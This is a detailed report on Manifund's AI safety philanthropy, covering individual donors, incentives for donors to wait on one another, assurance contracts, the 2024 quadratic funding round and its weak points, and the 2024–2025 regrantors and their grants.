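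Individual donors can give to projects, add to regrantors' budgets, or divide their money between the two. If a project misses its minimum funding, pledges to it return to the donors' accounts, but a gift to a regrantor is final. The donation form on Manifund's *Austin Chen* page, for example, describes such a gift as "not withdrawable".

Donors who find no suitable project can send their balance to an outside charity. Manifund's *Donate* lists several, but few people seem to have done this. At one point, donors had sent $1,370 to the Humane League, an animal welfare charity, and $650 to a fund run by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

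The account works much like a donor-advised fund, but Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* says donors should also be able to invest in companies and lend to them. In 2023, eight individuals added about $600 to the two regrantors' $40,000 investment in the startup that hoped to prevent tooth decay.

### Anton Makiievskyi and other donors

About 40 individuals gave to projects in 2023, and Manifund was surprised by how many of them it had never dealt with before. They gave an average of about $2,400, but that figure is skewed by the year's largest individual donation, Dylan Mavrides's $25,000 for Joseph Bloom, which made up more than a quarter of the total.

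Anton Makiievskyi came third on Manifund's list of the year's biggest individual donors, with $11,530. He is a former poker player who practices earning to give, which means making money in order to donate much of it. He also volunteered at Manifund for two weeks in the summer of 2023. He studied how the site came across to small and medium donors, interviewed donors and recipients, and encouraged highly rated applicants from the Nonlinear Network to post proposals. Manifund didn't report what the donors had told him.

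Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor on Manifund, lists about $391,000 in completed donations. He started with $1,000 each for Bloom, Lucy Farnik and Alexander Bistagne's project "Alignment Is Hard". Farnik withdrew $1,590 in total, so Makiievskyi probably paid for most of her project. He also gave $5,000 toward five AI safety hackathons, which the regrantor Renan Araujo matched. Araujo had run one of the organizer's earlier hackathons and thought it was good, but he wanted someone more technical to judge the results.

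Makiievskyi's largest gift was $150,000 for "Making God", a feature-length documentary that explains the risks of AI to a general audience. By mid-2025 the film had raised $204,000 on Manifund, nearly three-quarters of it from him. Kidd and Abramovitch gave $5,000 each from their regranting budgets that spring.

He also became an important donor to AI Safety Camp, a remote program where newcomers to the field work on research projects. While raising money for its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp warned, "Without private donors, we cannot continue this program." Makiievskyi gave that edition $20,000. *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* sought at least $20,000 and ideally $90,000. With 41 days left, nobody had pledged anything. Makiievskyi then gave $40,000. Manifund lists no regrants to the camp in the 2025 cycle, so a project that regrantors had passed over could still raise money on the site.

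Makiievskyi has chosen most of his projects himself, as other donors on Manifund generally do. He has also let others choose, giving $100,000 to ACX Grants, Scott Alexander's program, but only $100 to a regrantor's budget, Hubinger's.

Many people would advise individual donors against choosing projects themselves. *A Donor's Biggest Decision* concludes that donors working in their spare time are usually no more likely to find and check good opportunities than someone they could pay to do it full-time. Manifund recommends choosing projects directly only to donors who have strong opinions about a field and want to spend time evaluating proposals. But a website full of detailed proposals probably attracts people who enjoy reading them, which may be one reason regrantors' budgets have received so little.

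Regranting may best suit donors who never browse Manifund's site. *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors?* describes people who give perhaps $20,000 to $100,000 a year, most of them earning to give. They give too little to hire staff or to get personal advice from organizations such as Longview, and their jobs leave them little time for research. In 2026 Manifund appealed to much the same group, people earning to give at least $50,000 a year who care about AI safety but don't know the field well. It suggested thinking of regrantors as "part-time program officers".

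### How much individuals contribute

In 2023, donors with no regranting budget gave $95,000 of the $2.012 million that went to grants, or just under 5%, according to Manifund. They gave a much larger share of the money for impact certificates, $40,000 of $45,000. The certificate projects were small, and no regrantor had a large budget to spend on them.

The number of donors to a project is a poor indicator of where its money came from. MATS raised $190,000 from six individuals and two regrantors, but one of the regrantors, Tristan Hume, gave $150,000. Regrantors gave all but about $4,000 of the roughly $339,000 that Apollo raised.

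The eight projects that received the most from regrantors in the 2025 cycle raised about $1.24 million on Manifund, of which regrantors gave $1.11 million. Regrantors alone funded five of the eight, including Forethought and the Sydney research group Lyptus. They also gave all but about $1,000 of the $98,000 for AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI. Nearly all the money from other donors went to Lightcone Infrastructure and Apart Research.

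Manifund ranks these projects by the amount regrantors gave, so counting only these eight understates what individuals gave to AI safety through the site. "Making God" isn't among them, although Makiievskyi gave it more than the eight combined received in outside money.

The site's overall totals don't show how much individual donors gave either. Regrantors account for less than a third of all the money Manifund has sent to projects, but the rest includes a good deal of institutional money. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, for example, is a large user of the site.

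#### Lightcone Infrastructure

The four regrantors who backed Lightcone in the 2025 cycle gave $135,000 of the $238,000 it had raised on Manifund. One of them, Alexandra Bates, gave $50,000 because she wanted more AI safety events and better public discussion, both of which Lightcone's venue and websites support. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, by then a regrantor, gave $25,000, about half of what remained in his budget. He had meant to fund individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, but thought the venue was worth supporting.

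Most of the remaining $103,000, or 43% of the total, came in before three of the four regrantors gave anything, so it isn't evidence that other donors matched their grants. Lightcone had raised $82,000 by mid-2025 and has raised another $156,000 since. Regrantors gave $125,000 or $135,000 of that $156,000, depending on whether the $82,000 includes Thomas Larsen's $10,000 from June. Other donors therefore gave $21,000 to $31,000, or 13% to 20% of the money raised since mid-2025. Lightcone also entered Manifund's 2024 quadratic funding round, which rewarded projects for having many contributors, so some of the earlier money may have come from the round's matching pool.

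Manifund was a secondary fundraising channel for Lightcone Infrastructure, which had raised $1,458,355 of a $2 million goal on the donation site Every.org from 69 supporters, an average of about $21,000 each. Individuals could donate there instead, but regrantors had to use Manifund because their budgets were there.

#### Apart Research

Apart Research runs hackathons and research programs for people entering AI safety. In its 2025 appeal, it sought $954,800, with a minimum of $10,000, and raised $135,000. Regrantors gave $115,000 of that, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo. Other donors gave about $20,000, or 15%.

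The appeal raised only 14% of its goal, but Apart could keep the money because the minimum was about 1% of the goal. In an update on Manifund, its team promised supporters a newsletter and described a reorganization, with new priorities and more frequent research sprints. Donors had helped keep Apart running, but an early donor could not have known whether Apart would raise the rest of its budget.

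### Waiting for someone else to pay

Suppose Ann and Ben both want a $10,000 AI safety study funded. Ann's second choice is a documentary, and Ben's is a biosecurity project. If Ann pays for the study, Ben can spend his money on biosecurity and get both things he wanted. Ann would rather Ben paid, so that she could fund the documentary. If each waits for the other, the study may never start.

Donors have an incentive to wait for others to give first, which is the "funder chicken" that slowed regrantors in 2023. A donor who gives early usually gains nothing by it and has less money left for other things. Startup investors have the opposite incentive, as Manifund points out, because they may lose the chance to buy a share if they wait.

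Minimum funding protects Ann from paying for half a study, but she still has a reason to wait if she thinks Ben will pay for all of it. The rule also stops helping once a project reaches its minimum. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd explained that he gave exactly the $25,000 minimum so that other donors would have time to consider contributing. The project could then go ahead without them, so they had no need to hurry.

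Matching offers give donors a reason to act. Rachel Weinberg's 10% match for Timaeus added $100 to a gift of $1,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match gifts to Lightcone at 12.5% and gifts to AI Safety Camp at 100%, the latter up to $90,000. The camp's match would double Makiievskyi's $40,000 if it qualified. That offer had a March 31, 2026 deadline, but the camp's proposal had no pledges when Makiievskyi found it. In March, Manifund (2026) announced a similar match for Mox, its workspace in San Francisco. An anonymous donor would match up to $100,000, but only if Mox raised at least $50,000, so each gift below that threshold also helped Mox qualify for the match.

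A match changes the result only if the matching donor would otherwise have kept the money or spent it on something worse. If the donor would have given the same project $100,000 anyway, the offer affects when other people give and misleads those people about how much good their gifts do.

Another idea is to pay early donors back. A commenter on Manifund's account of Timaeus imagined a small funder giving an organization $50,000, a large funder later giving it $500,000, and the organization then returning the first $50,000. The small funder would then have a reason to back projects it expected large funders to like later. Something similar happened with a project unrelated to AI, which aimed to reduce people's need for sleep. In Manifund's *Ozempic for sleep*, Isaak Freeman announced that he had found a large outside funder and that it was "only fair" to return everyone's personal donations.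 But he decided this after people had donated, so it can't have encouraged them to give.

### Dominance assurance contracts

In 1998, the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a more elaborate remedy, the dominant assurance contract, which he describes as a Kickstarter contract with a bonus on top of the refund.

*The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* gives the example of Bob, who wants to pave a road for a village of ten people. The road costs $90 and is worth $15 to each of them, and contributing takes $1 worth of trouble. If all ten share the cost, each pays $9 and comes out $5 ahead. But Frank, one of the villagers, notices that if the other nine pay for the road without him, he gets the full $15 for nothing. If he contributes and nobody else does, he gets his money back but has wasted $1. He does better by refusing in either case, and so does everyone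 else, so Bob can't raise the money.

Bob then changes the terms. He will build the road only if all ten contribute, and he puts up $20 of his own, which the contributors will share if anyone refuses. The table shows what Frank gains under each arrangement.

| What the other nine do | Frank contributes | Frank refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appeal: all contribute | $5 | $15 |
| Ordinary appeal: none contribute | –$1 | $0 |
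| With Bob's contract: all contribute | $5 | $0 |
| With Bob's contract: none contribute | $19 | $0 |

Contributing is now better whatever the others do. In the least attractive case, eight of the others contribute and one refuses. The nine contributors then share the $20, and Frank gets $2.22, or $1.22 after subtracting $1 for his trouble. If all ten follow this reasoning, Bob builds the road and never pays the bonus.

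A commenter on *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* objected that the contract solves the coordination problem but not free riding. Bob largely avoids free riding by requiring everyone to contribute, so Frank can't refuse and still get the road. Real projects can rarely require this. On Manifund, a sponsor might offer a $500 bonus on a project with a $10,000 minimum. If donors pledged only $4,000, each would get their pledge back plus an eighth of it. That should attract donors who fear the project will fail, but someone who expects others to reach $10,000 still has no reason to join them. The bonus might also attract people who expect the project to fail and mainly want a share of the $500.

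Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) reports that Tabarrok, Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas tested the contract successfully in the laboratory. Their research focused on getting people to contribute early, which Manifund's donors are reluctant to do. But participants in an experiment know what the shared project is worth to them. Donors to AI safety research may be waiting because they doubt the research is any good, and a refund bonus doesn't resolve that doubt.

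No AI safety project on Manifund appears to have used such a contract. Weinberg chose a match for Timaeus instead, and at the end of 2023 Manifund still listed the idea among those it might try. Manifund used what it called "assurance contract auctions" for some impact certificates, to help contributors coordinate to fund a project. Someone posted a proposal on Manifund for a website where anyone could set up an assurance contract, complaining that one existing attempt had been under construction for two years and that another required its staff to handle every project.

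Regrantors may have made the contracts less necessary, because a regrantor with $25,000 can often meet a project's minimum alone. Under a contract, a sponsor would have to find the bonus money, explain an unfamiliar arrangement and pay out whenever a project missed its minimum.

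## EA Community Choice: the 2024 quadratic funding round

In quadratic funding, a sponsor tops up people's donations, adding more when many people give a little than when a few give a lot. Like Tabarrok's contract, it is meant to stop donors from waiting for one another, but the extra money goes to the project instead of the donors.

In August 2024, Manifund used quadratic funding to distribute $100,000 in its EA Community Choice round. It gave effective altruists another $100,000 to donate, so most of them were giving away the sponsor's money.

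### Who could vote, and for what

One anonymous donor gave all $200,000, Chen wrote in *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* (2024). Manifund said only that the donor was a committed effective altruist and that the money had not come from FTX. Chen suspected that the few grantmakers who made most funding decisions were missing local knowledge, and he wanted the community to have a say.

Every voter who signed up could claim $100 from Manifund, plus $100 for each of seven signs of involvement, up to a total of $800. Five of these were pledging 10% of their income, organizing a group, having at least 100 points on the EA Forum, volunteering at certain conferences and working full-time in effective altruism. The other two were having done any of these before 2022 and already having a Manifund account.

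Projects qualified if they helped people learn about effective altruism, meet others in the movement or do more good. Manifund's examples included local groups, coworking spaces, podcasts, forecasting software, AI Safety Camp and Apart's hackathons. Voters could support projects they worked on if they said so in a comment. They could also add their own money, which was also matched.

Projects could register from August 13. Voting opened on August 21 and closed on September 3, a few days later than planned. More than 50 projects and 350 people had signed up before voting began, and Manifund's *EA Community Choice* page now lists 79 projects and 340 participants. An equal split of the $100,000 among all 340 would have given each about $294. The page also shows a total of $978,000, but this presumably covers everything these projects have raised on the site.

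### How the formula works

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) proposed quadratic funding in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* to help sponsors who have money for shared projects but don't know which ones people value.

Suppose sixteen people would each gain 50 cents if a shared project had one more dollar to spend. Together they would gain $8, but a selfish person won't pay a dollar to get 50 cents back. Quadratic funding changes what that dollar buys. It sets a project's total funding, F, from the individual contributions, c:

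F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If all sixteen have given the same amount, one more dollar from any of them raises F by about $16, and the person who gave it now gains $8. They keep giving until an extra dollar of spending is worth a sixteenth of a dollar to each of them, or $1 to the whole group. Any further spending would cost more than it was worth. Buterin and colleagues proved that, under standard economic assumptions, the formula funds every project at this best level.

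The sponsor pays the difference between F and what people gave. Few sponsors can afford the full difference, so in practice they divide a fixed pool in proportion to it. Here are three projects that have each raised $400, with a pool of $3,600:

| Donations | Sum of square roots | Squared | Minus donations | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 donors of $25 | 80 | 6,400 | 6,000 | $3,000 |
| 4 donors of $100 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,200 | $600 |
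| 1 donor of $400 | 20 | 400 | 0 | $0 |

The results add up to 7,200, twice the size of the pool, so each project gets half its result. Buterin and colleagues showed that a fixed budget reduces funding for every widely supported project by roughly the same factor, so the available money is still divided in roughly the right proportions.

The match can also be calculated from pairs of donors. Each pair adds twice the square root of the product of their two gifts. Sixteen donors of $25 form 120 pairs worth $50 each, for a total of $6,000. Four donors of $100 form six pairs worth $200 each, for a total of $1,200. A single donor forms no pairs and so receives no match.

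Manifund describes the match as proportional to the squared sum, without the subtraction. Taken literally, that formula would have given the three projects about $2,743, $686 and $171, so even the project with one donor would have received a match. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes the version with the subtraction, which Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software, used for years. Manifund cited Gitcoin as a precedent.

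### Where the matching money went

Manifund lists 54 matching payments, which add up to $99,230. These were the largest:

| Project | Match | AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $24,628 | Partly |
| Act I | $14,830 | Yes |
| Connect For Animals | $14,216 | No |
| New Roots Institute | $10,071 | No |
| Thrive Philanthropy | $3,133 | No |
| Animal Advocacy Africa | $2,975 | No |
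| 80,000 Hours | $2,566 | Partly |
| AI, Animals, and Digital Minds 2025 | $1,795 | Partly |

The first four received 64% of the money, and the median payment was about $480. Matching funds from the round made up about 30% of what Lightcone had raised on Manifund by mid-2025.

Judging by their titles, eleven of the 54 projects were clearly about AI safety. They received about $18,900, or 19% of the total, and most of that went to Act I, which studies how groups of AI models and people behave together. MATS received $1,501, a tenth of what Act I received. Thirteen projects for animals received about $35,700, or 36%. In 2023, about three-quarters of the money Manifund sent out had gone to technical AI safety. The 2024 round was for community projects, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the voters clearly had different priorities from the regrantors.

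Arepo (2024), a pseudonymous voter, gave one explanation in *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*. He and his partner spent three "date nights" dividing his $600. He found the animal welfare proposals much more convincing than the AI ones, which seemed less carefully planned and came from teams with weaker track records. He admitted he was already fairly skeptical of AI risk. He also suspected that the best AI projects had less need to enter because they already had plenty of money.

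### Popular projects and useful ones

Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed funding rounds on Gitcoin. Six complained that quadratic funding favored the most popular projects, and one said the usual complaint was that it was "more of a 'popularity contest'". Donors had no time to read every description, so they gave to projects they already knew.

This could easily have happened on Manifund, where voters had two weeks to consider dozens of proposals. Many of the voters must have read LessWrong, Lightcone's website. But quadratic funding is meant to reward widely shared benefits, so a website with many grateful readers should do well, and Lightcone's large match is not in itself a sign of failure.

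Manifund announced no limit on how much of the matching pool one project could receive, though most Gitcoin rounds set one. A $10,000 limit would have freed about $23,700 from the four largest matches, enough to raise every other match by about two-thirds.

Miller and colleagues also found a problem in the theory, because the proof assumes that people donate for their own benefit. If they also donate out of concern for others, the formula gives too much to the projects they support, and when the pool is fixed, the excess comes out of other projects' funding. In one of their examples, one project would benefit two people and another would benefit only one, but many outsiders donate to the second out of sympathy. As the number of outsiders grows, the second project receives nearly the whole pool.

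Quadratic funding is an awkward fit for effective altruists, because they try to give for the benefit of others. Manifund suggested that people vote according to how much they had personally benefited from a project, which fits the theory fairly well, but it let them vote however they liked. People who voted to end factory farming weren't voting for their own benefit. But a rule that counted only voters' own benefits would have ignored animals, which can't vote.

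With a fixed pool, a voter who splits his money among all the projects he likes can also leave them with less in total. A commenter on the announcement imagined three voters with $1 each and a $3 pool. One voter gives her dollar to charity B and another gives his to C. The third likes A and B equally and thinks C is useless. Under Manifund's wording, if he gives his whole dollar to B, A and B together receive $2.40 of the pool. If he splits it between them, they receive $2.32 and the difference goes to C. Another commenter replied that the effect is small when each project is small compared with the pool. Most projects in the round were that small, but Lightcone took a quarter of the money.

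### Voting with someone else's money

Buterin and colleagues assumed that people contribute their own money. Someone who gives $25 of her own gives up whatever else she could have bought with it, which is good evidence that she values the project. Manifund's voters could not keep the money, so a $25 vote showed only that they preferred that project to the others on the list. The formula still counted that vote the same as $25 of someone's own money.

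The $100,000 ran out within hours, so who got a vote depended partly on who happened to be online that day. Arepo's partner was among those who missed it. The bonuses also favored established members, although the square roots reduced this advantage. A voter who put $800 into one project added about 28 to its sum of square roots, compared with 10 for a voter who put in $100.

Arepo took "a very dim view" of people who gave most of their money to themselves. As far as he had seen, most voters with projects in the round gave their own projects nothing, and a handful gave them everything. He thought the round was valuable mainly for what it showed about people's opinions, and that self-donation turned it into a "first-come-first-served goldrush". His partner minded self-donation less when the project was a group whose work had helped the donor, and more when it was one person, who was then more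 or less paying themselves.

### Trading votes and inventing voters

Two organizers who each have $100 to give can gain matching funds by trading donations. If each supports only their own project, each project has one donor and gets no match. If each gives $50 to both projects, each project still receives $100 in donations but now has two donors, which earns it a match of $100 before scaling. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) analyzes a similar trade in quadratic voting, a related method, and finds that each partner's voting power rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

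Such trades may be common. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, found a significant amount of reciprocal backing on Gitcoin. The backing might have been strategic, or people who work in the same field may simply like each other's projects.

Buterin and colleagues thought large conspiracies would tend to collapse. In their example, 100 people contribute $1,000 each, the sponsor's money brings the total to $1 million, and they divide it equally, for a profit of $9,000 each. But anyone who secretly keeps their $1,000 ends up $801 better off than if they had paid. This protection was weaker on Manifund. Voters could not keep the money they didn't donate, and because every donation was public, colluding voters could check that their partners had kept the bargain.

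The announcement didn't forbid vote trading. One commenter urged Manifund to set clear rules, since people might trade votes without realizing that it distorted the match. Another had assumed that trading was basically fine, at least between people who cared somewhat about each other's projects.

False accounts are a more serious threat. In the $3,600 example, the single donor of $400 could pose as sixteen donors of $25. His project's result would rise from 0 to 6,000 and its match from nothing to $1,636. The match for the project with sixteen real donors would fall from $3,000 to $1,636, and the match for the project with four donors would fall from $600 to $327. On Manifund, a cheat could also have claimed at least $100 of the sponsor's money for each false account.

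Chen said he wasn't very worried because he trusted the community, the sums were small, and the money could go only to projects. He planned to take people's word about their roles, perhaps checking that they existed, and to watch for people opening several accounts. He expected other users to notice strange patterns in the public donations, and he reserved the right to change the rules if anyone exploited them. For a future round, he suggested making voters donate $10 of their own, which they would lose if they had lied.

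Chen had no special defense against collusion, though he mentioned one that Buterin had proposed. *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019) explains that this defense limits how much matching money any pair of donors can generate, so two employees can't earn a huge match by each giving a huge sum. Manifund kept the ordinary formula because it was well tested and because Chen hoped it would interest people in unusual ways of funding.

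Manifund also leaned against letting people pay to take money away from projects they considered harmful. Buterin and colleagues thought such negative contributions could deter cheating, because anyone could use them against a suspicious project. Manifund worried about complexity and "bad vibes". One commenter called Manifund's position irresponsible, while another warned that a few people with a grudge could use small negative votes to silence someone.

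### Reactions and what followed

Someone who ran an effective altruism organization refused to take part because applicants could not vet an anonymous donor themselves, and Manifund's published governance documents did not reassure him enough to trust its judgment. Others replied that few charities would investigate the source of $5,000 or $10,000. Most matches were far smaller than that.

Voters were more enthusiastic. Arepo called the round a great initiative and published his and his partner's notes on every project, including those they rejected. Another participant thought that even a few hundred dollars showed volunteers that others valued their work, which might matter most to people far from San Francisco and London. Other funders could easily overlook such small, volunteer-run projects.

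At least one applicant, the research organization Rethink Priorities, wanted votes as much as money. It asked on Manifund for help paying for a survey of effective altruists, and hoped the round would show institutional funders that people wanted the survey. A fund had covered half the cost but wanted to see others contribute. The 54 matches include no payment for the survey.

Chen had said that Manifund would decide whether to run more rounds based on the response, and that a success might attract institutional donors. He thought another round would need at least $100,000, which small donations were unlikely to provide. Manifund does not appear to have published a review of the results. As of June 2026, it listed only one EA Community Choice round.

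## The 2024 and 2025 regrantors and their grants

Regrantors kept making grants while voters divided the quadratic funding pool, but Manifund published much less about regranting in 2024 than in 2023 or 2025. In 2025 it raised $2.25 million for a new group of regrantors, and it has listed all their grants.

### Regranting in 2024

Manifund says it has run AI safety regranting every year since 2023, but it doesn't seem to have announced a new group of regrantors for 2024. Between May and December 2024, its newsletter, *The Fox Says*, covered impact certificates, the EA Community Choice round and a one-day festival, but had no post introducing regrantors. In a review of early 2024, Manifund mentioned "our regranting program from last year", as if the program had ended.

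An undated list of people on Manifund, from before the 2025 group joined, begins with all the regrantors identified from the first year except Qualy the Lightbulb, followed by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Neel Nanda. Manifund's *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors* also called Nanda a regrantor in October 2024. Many people on the list had probably spent their budgets by then. Nanda, Kidd, Hendrycks, Aschenbrenner and Gleave were among those who made grants between January 2024 and March 2025.

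Manifund's announcements give no budgets for 2024, and the figures on other sites are unreliable. Longterm Wiki's *Funding Program*, an entry in an online database, lists the 2024 total as $1.4 million. An AI model that checked the entry in 2026 flagged this total as inconsistent with the individual budgets on the source page, and gave their sum as $1.575 million. But the budgets it quoted add up to $1.75 million: one each of $350,000, $200,000 and $150,000, two of $125,000, and eight of $100,000.

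These figures also appear to be the 2025 budgets. Longterm Wiki's *Manifund Regranting Program* includes a March 2026 copy of Manifund's regranting page, which lists $350,000 for Nanda, $200,000 for Becker and $150,000 for Leech. Leech was not yet a regrantor in 2024. The page has a tab for each year, so a program that copied its text could easily have assigned the 2025 budgets to the wrong year.

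Manifund made roughly $1.2 million in regrants from January 2024 to March 2025, judging by its own totals. By mid-2026 it counted $5.1 million in regrants since the program began, of which about $1.9 million came from 2023 and about $2.0 million from the 2025 cycle. Some of the $1.2 million probably came from D, the anonymous first-year donor, whose regrantors were still spending D's money in January 2024. Manifund hasn't said who provided the rest. D had been open to funding a second year. Open Philanthropy had turned down Manifund's request in 2023, and Manifund's announcements give no indication that Open Philanthropy later changed its mind.

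### The main grants before the 2025 cycle

Three grants account for $550,000 of the estimated $1.2 million. Aschenbrenner gave Epoch AI $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark, or standard test, for advanced AI models. He argued on Manifund that good benchmarks help people forecast when AI might be able to automate AI research, and that credible forecasts are valuable to policymakers. His main reservation was that "it's a pilot, it might not work." Epoch had money for its other projects but none for this one. Benchmarks are expensive because their developers must pay to run the models and to have people label data.

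Richardson wondered whether the lack of other funding meant that Epoch's leaders and usual backers thought less of the project. He also worried that companies might train on the test, partly because of FrontierMath, Epoch's earlier set of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath and had sole access to it, apart from some problems that Epoch held back. Companies now improve their models by rewarding correct answers, so hard problems with reliable answers are valuable to them.

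When another Manifund user expressed doubts about Epoch, Kidd asked whether funding it through the site wouldn't "reduce their dependence on OpenAI". This is a good argument if the companies don't get hold of the new benchmark, but outsiders couldn't check that because the proposal was confidential.

Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a platform at his own Center for AI Safety. It launched in April 2025 as AI Frontiers, with Hendrycks as editor-in-chief. Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how well AI companies manage risk. He considered it one of very few policy organizations in the European Union to have gained any traction, and the only one he could think of in France. SaferAI also could not take money from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder.

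Richardson was not convinced by the SaferAI grant. Gleave's comments and SaferAI's proposal both raised the concern that its leaders were inexperienced for an organization growing so quickly. Richardson argued that if SaferAI lacked management as well as money, more money would achieve less there than at a group that lacked only money. He was happier for the grant to pay the executive director, who had not been drawing a salary, than to pay for junior staff.

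Chen noticed that each of the three grants was for at least $100,000, came from a single, extremely busy regrantor, and went to an established organization that already had plenty of money. He compared such grants to topping up a startup after its first large investment round, when everyone already knows it is good. For 2025, he wanted more regrantors, in more fields, with smaller budgets each.

### Choosing the 2025 regrantors

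Manifund announced the first ten regrantors on April 22, 2025, two days before it published Richardson's review. Each had a budget of at least $100,000, twice the smaller budgets of 2023. The largest of the ten budgets was somewhat below the $400,000 that D's regrantors could have.

Manifund didn't name its donors in the announcement, but wrote that "our donors aren't excited to funge against OpenPhil dollars", meaning they didn't want to pay for projects that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded. Open Philanthropy was therefore probably not one of them. Manifund also offered people who gave $50,000 or more a say in choosing regrantors. The minimum in 2023 was $100,000.

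Manifund wanted regrantors with good taste, meaning a record of backing people and projects early and being right. It compared the job to investing in startups, where the usual advice is to judge the founders more than their ideas. It also wanted people with time to look for grants, preferably in jobs that already brought them leads, so it thought a manager might do better than a researcher. It wanted the group to cover different places, subjects and kinds of organization, including rival AI companies. Manifund mostly avoided professional grantmakers, because they could find money for a good project anyway.

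Several of the ten had received Manifund grants. Marius Hobbhahn received one at Apollo, Tamay Besiroglu at Epoch, and Leech for his review of AI safety research. Lisa Thiergart received $30,000 for the brain-computer project that had not started months later. Manifund sees former recipients as people whose work it already knows. But someone who runs a good project may not be good at choosing projects to fund, and selecting regrantors this way also keeps the money within the same group of people.

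The first ten rows of the table show the regrantors announced in April 2025, and the other four joined later or had been regrantors before. The totals are sums of the grants Manifund lists, most of them rounded to the nearest $1,000.

| Regrantor | Work | Grants | Total | Largest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | 22 | $450,000 | Forethought |
| Lisa Thiergart | SL5 Task Force, which works on security for AI | 0 | $0 | – |
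| Lauren Mangla | Constellation, an AI safety research center; later the AI Futures Project | 4 | $100,000 | Lightcone |
| Aidan O'Gara | Longview | 0 | $0 | – |
| Gavin Leech | Arb | 9 | $168,000 | Film on gradual disempowerment |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo Research | 10 | $83,000 | Lightcone |
| Thomas Larsen | AI Futures Project | 5 | $100,000 | Acausal research; world-models research |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Mechanize, an AI startup | 0 | $0 | – |
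| Richard Ngo | Independent | 3 | $120,000 | Apart |
| Joel Becker | METR | 11 | $351,000 | Lyptus Research |
| Ryan Kidd | MATS | 38 | $215,000 | Luthien; Inspect Evals |
| Ethan Perez | Anthropic | 2 | $110,000 | Forethought |
| Alexandra Bates | Constellation | 2 | $100,000 | Forethought; Lightcone |
| Marcus Abramovitch | Cryptocurrency fund | 7 | $95,000 | Project on isolating hazardous knowledge |

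Chen also made 30 grants worth about $92,000. Sempere and Isaak Freeman gave $100 each.

Three of the first ten regrantors made no grants, and Manifund hasn't said why. O'Gara's case is the most disappointing, because Manifund had exempted him from its rule about professional grantmakers.

### Where the 2025 money went

In the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026, regrantors made 146 grants worth about $2.0 million, from a budget of $2.1 million. Manifund had raised $2.25 million by April 2025. It hasn't explained why the budget was smaller, but its fee could account for the difference. If the $2.25 million included the extra 5% that Manifund asks of large donors, $2.14 million would have been left for grants.

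Manifund evidently adjusted the budgets during the cycle. The 13 budgets that Longterm Wiki's checker quoted left about $350,000 of the $2.1 million unassigned. By the end of March 2026, Becker had granted almost exactly his listed budget of $200,000, and in April he granted another $150,000. Nanda granted $100,000 more than his listed budget. They may have had money left from earlier years, but Manifund probably raised their budgets because they were finding good projects. If so, it was rewarding active regrantors, as it had promised to do in 2023, and the regrantors who made no grants did not tie up much money.

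A few people therefore made most of the decisions. Nanda and Becker together directed 40% of the money, so a project's chances depended heavily on whether it appealed to Nanda, whose field is interpretability, or to Becker, who evaluates AI models. Manifund had described regranting as a way to decentralize funding, and giving budgets to 14 people was still less centralized than having one committee decide.

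Regrantors gave about $480,000 in the first three months and $261,000 in the last three, so the rush at the end of 2023 did not recur. They gave the most in the first quarter of 2026, $582,000, mostly because of Forethought.

The average grant was a little under $14,000. The median was only about $6,500, because a few very large grants pull up the average:

| Size of grant | Number | Total | Share of the money |
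|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | 54 | $93,000 | 5% |
| $5,000 to $50,000 | 86 | $1,245,000 | 63% |
| Over $50,000 | 6 | $645,000 | 33% |

Small grants are expensive to handle. Manifund must check each project, send the money and answer questions, but a 5% fee on the 54 smallest grants averages about $86. Fees on the larger grants in effect pay for this work.

Some of the money went to causes other than AI safety. Abramovitch gave $8,000 for videos on free speech in Britain and $20,000 for a YouTube channel about progress studies, which looks at why technology and living standards improve. Chen contributed to projects on organ donation and the killing of male chicks. Judging by their titles, though, projects with no clear connection to AI received less than 5% of the total.

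### Many small grants or one large one

Kidd and Nanda used their budgets very differently. Kidd made 38 grants to 36 projects. The grants averaged about $5,600, and none exceeded $20,000. Eight of them, totaling about $10,500, helped people attend or present at conferences. One researcher received $600 to present a poster in Tokyo, and another $502 to travel from China to a conference on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. Kidd also gave $7,000 to a musical about AI safety and $12,000 to a group that planned exchanges on AI governance with a focus on China.

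Manifund said regranting was good for this sort of grant. A foundation that takes three months to decide can't help someone pay for a conference flight that leaves in two weeks. But speed didn't matter for every grant. Kidd gave $1,000 toward a poster presentation that had already taken place. The money may have helped someone who had paid for the trip themselves, but it couldn't affect whether they went.

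Kidd meets many young researchers through his job at MATS, which helps explain how he found so many projects. He also has ties to some of the people he supports. In late 2024 or early 2025, he disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to AI Safety ANZ, an Australian and New Zealand group, and that its head had recently invited him to speak. He later made two grants, totaling $5,000, to help people travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference.

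Nanda gave 44% of his money to Forethought. His other 21 grants averaged $12,000, about twice as much as Kidd's, and many funded technical work close to his own. For example, he gave $13,000 to maintain the interpretability software TransformerLens and $19,000 for statistical modeling of how capable language models are. But he also gave $8,000 to someone who wanted to reach ten million people with TikTok videos about AI safety, and $50,000 for philanthropic advising.

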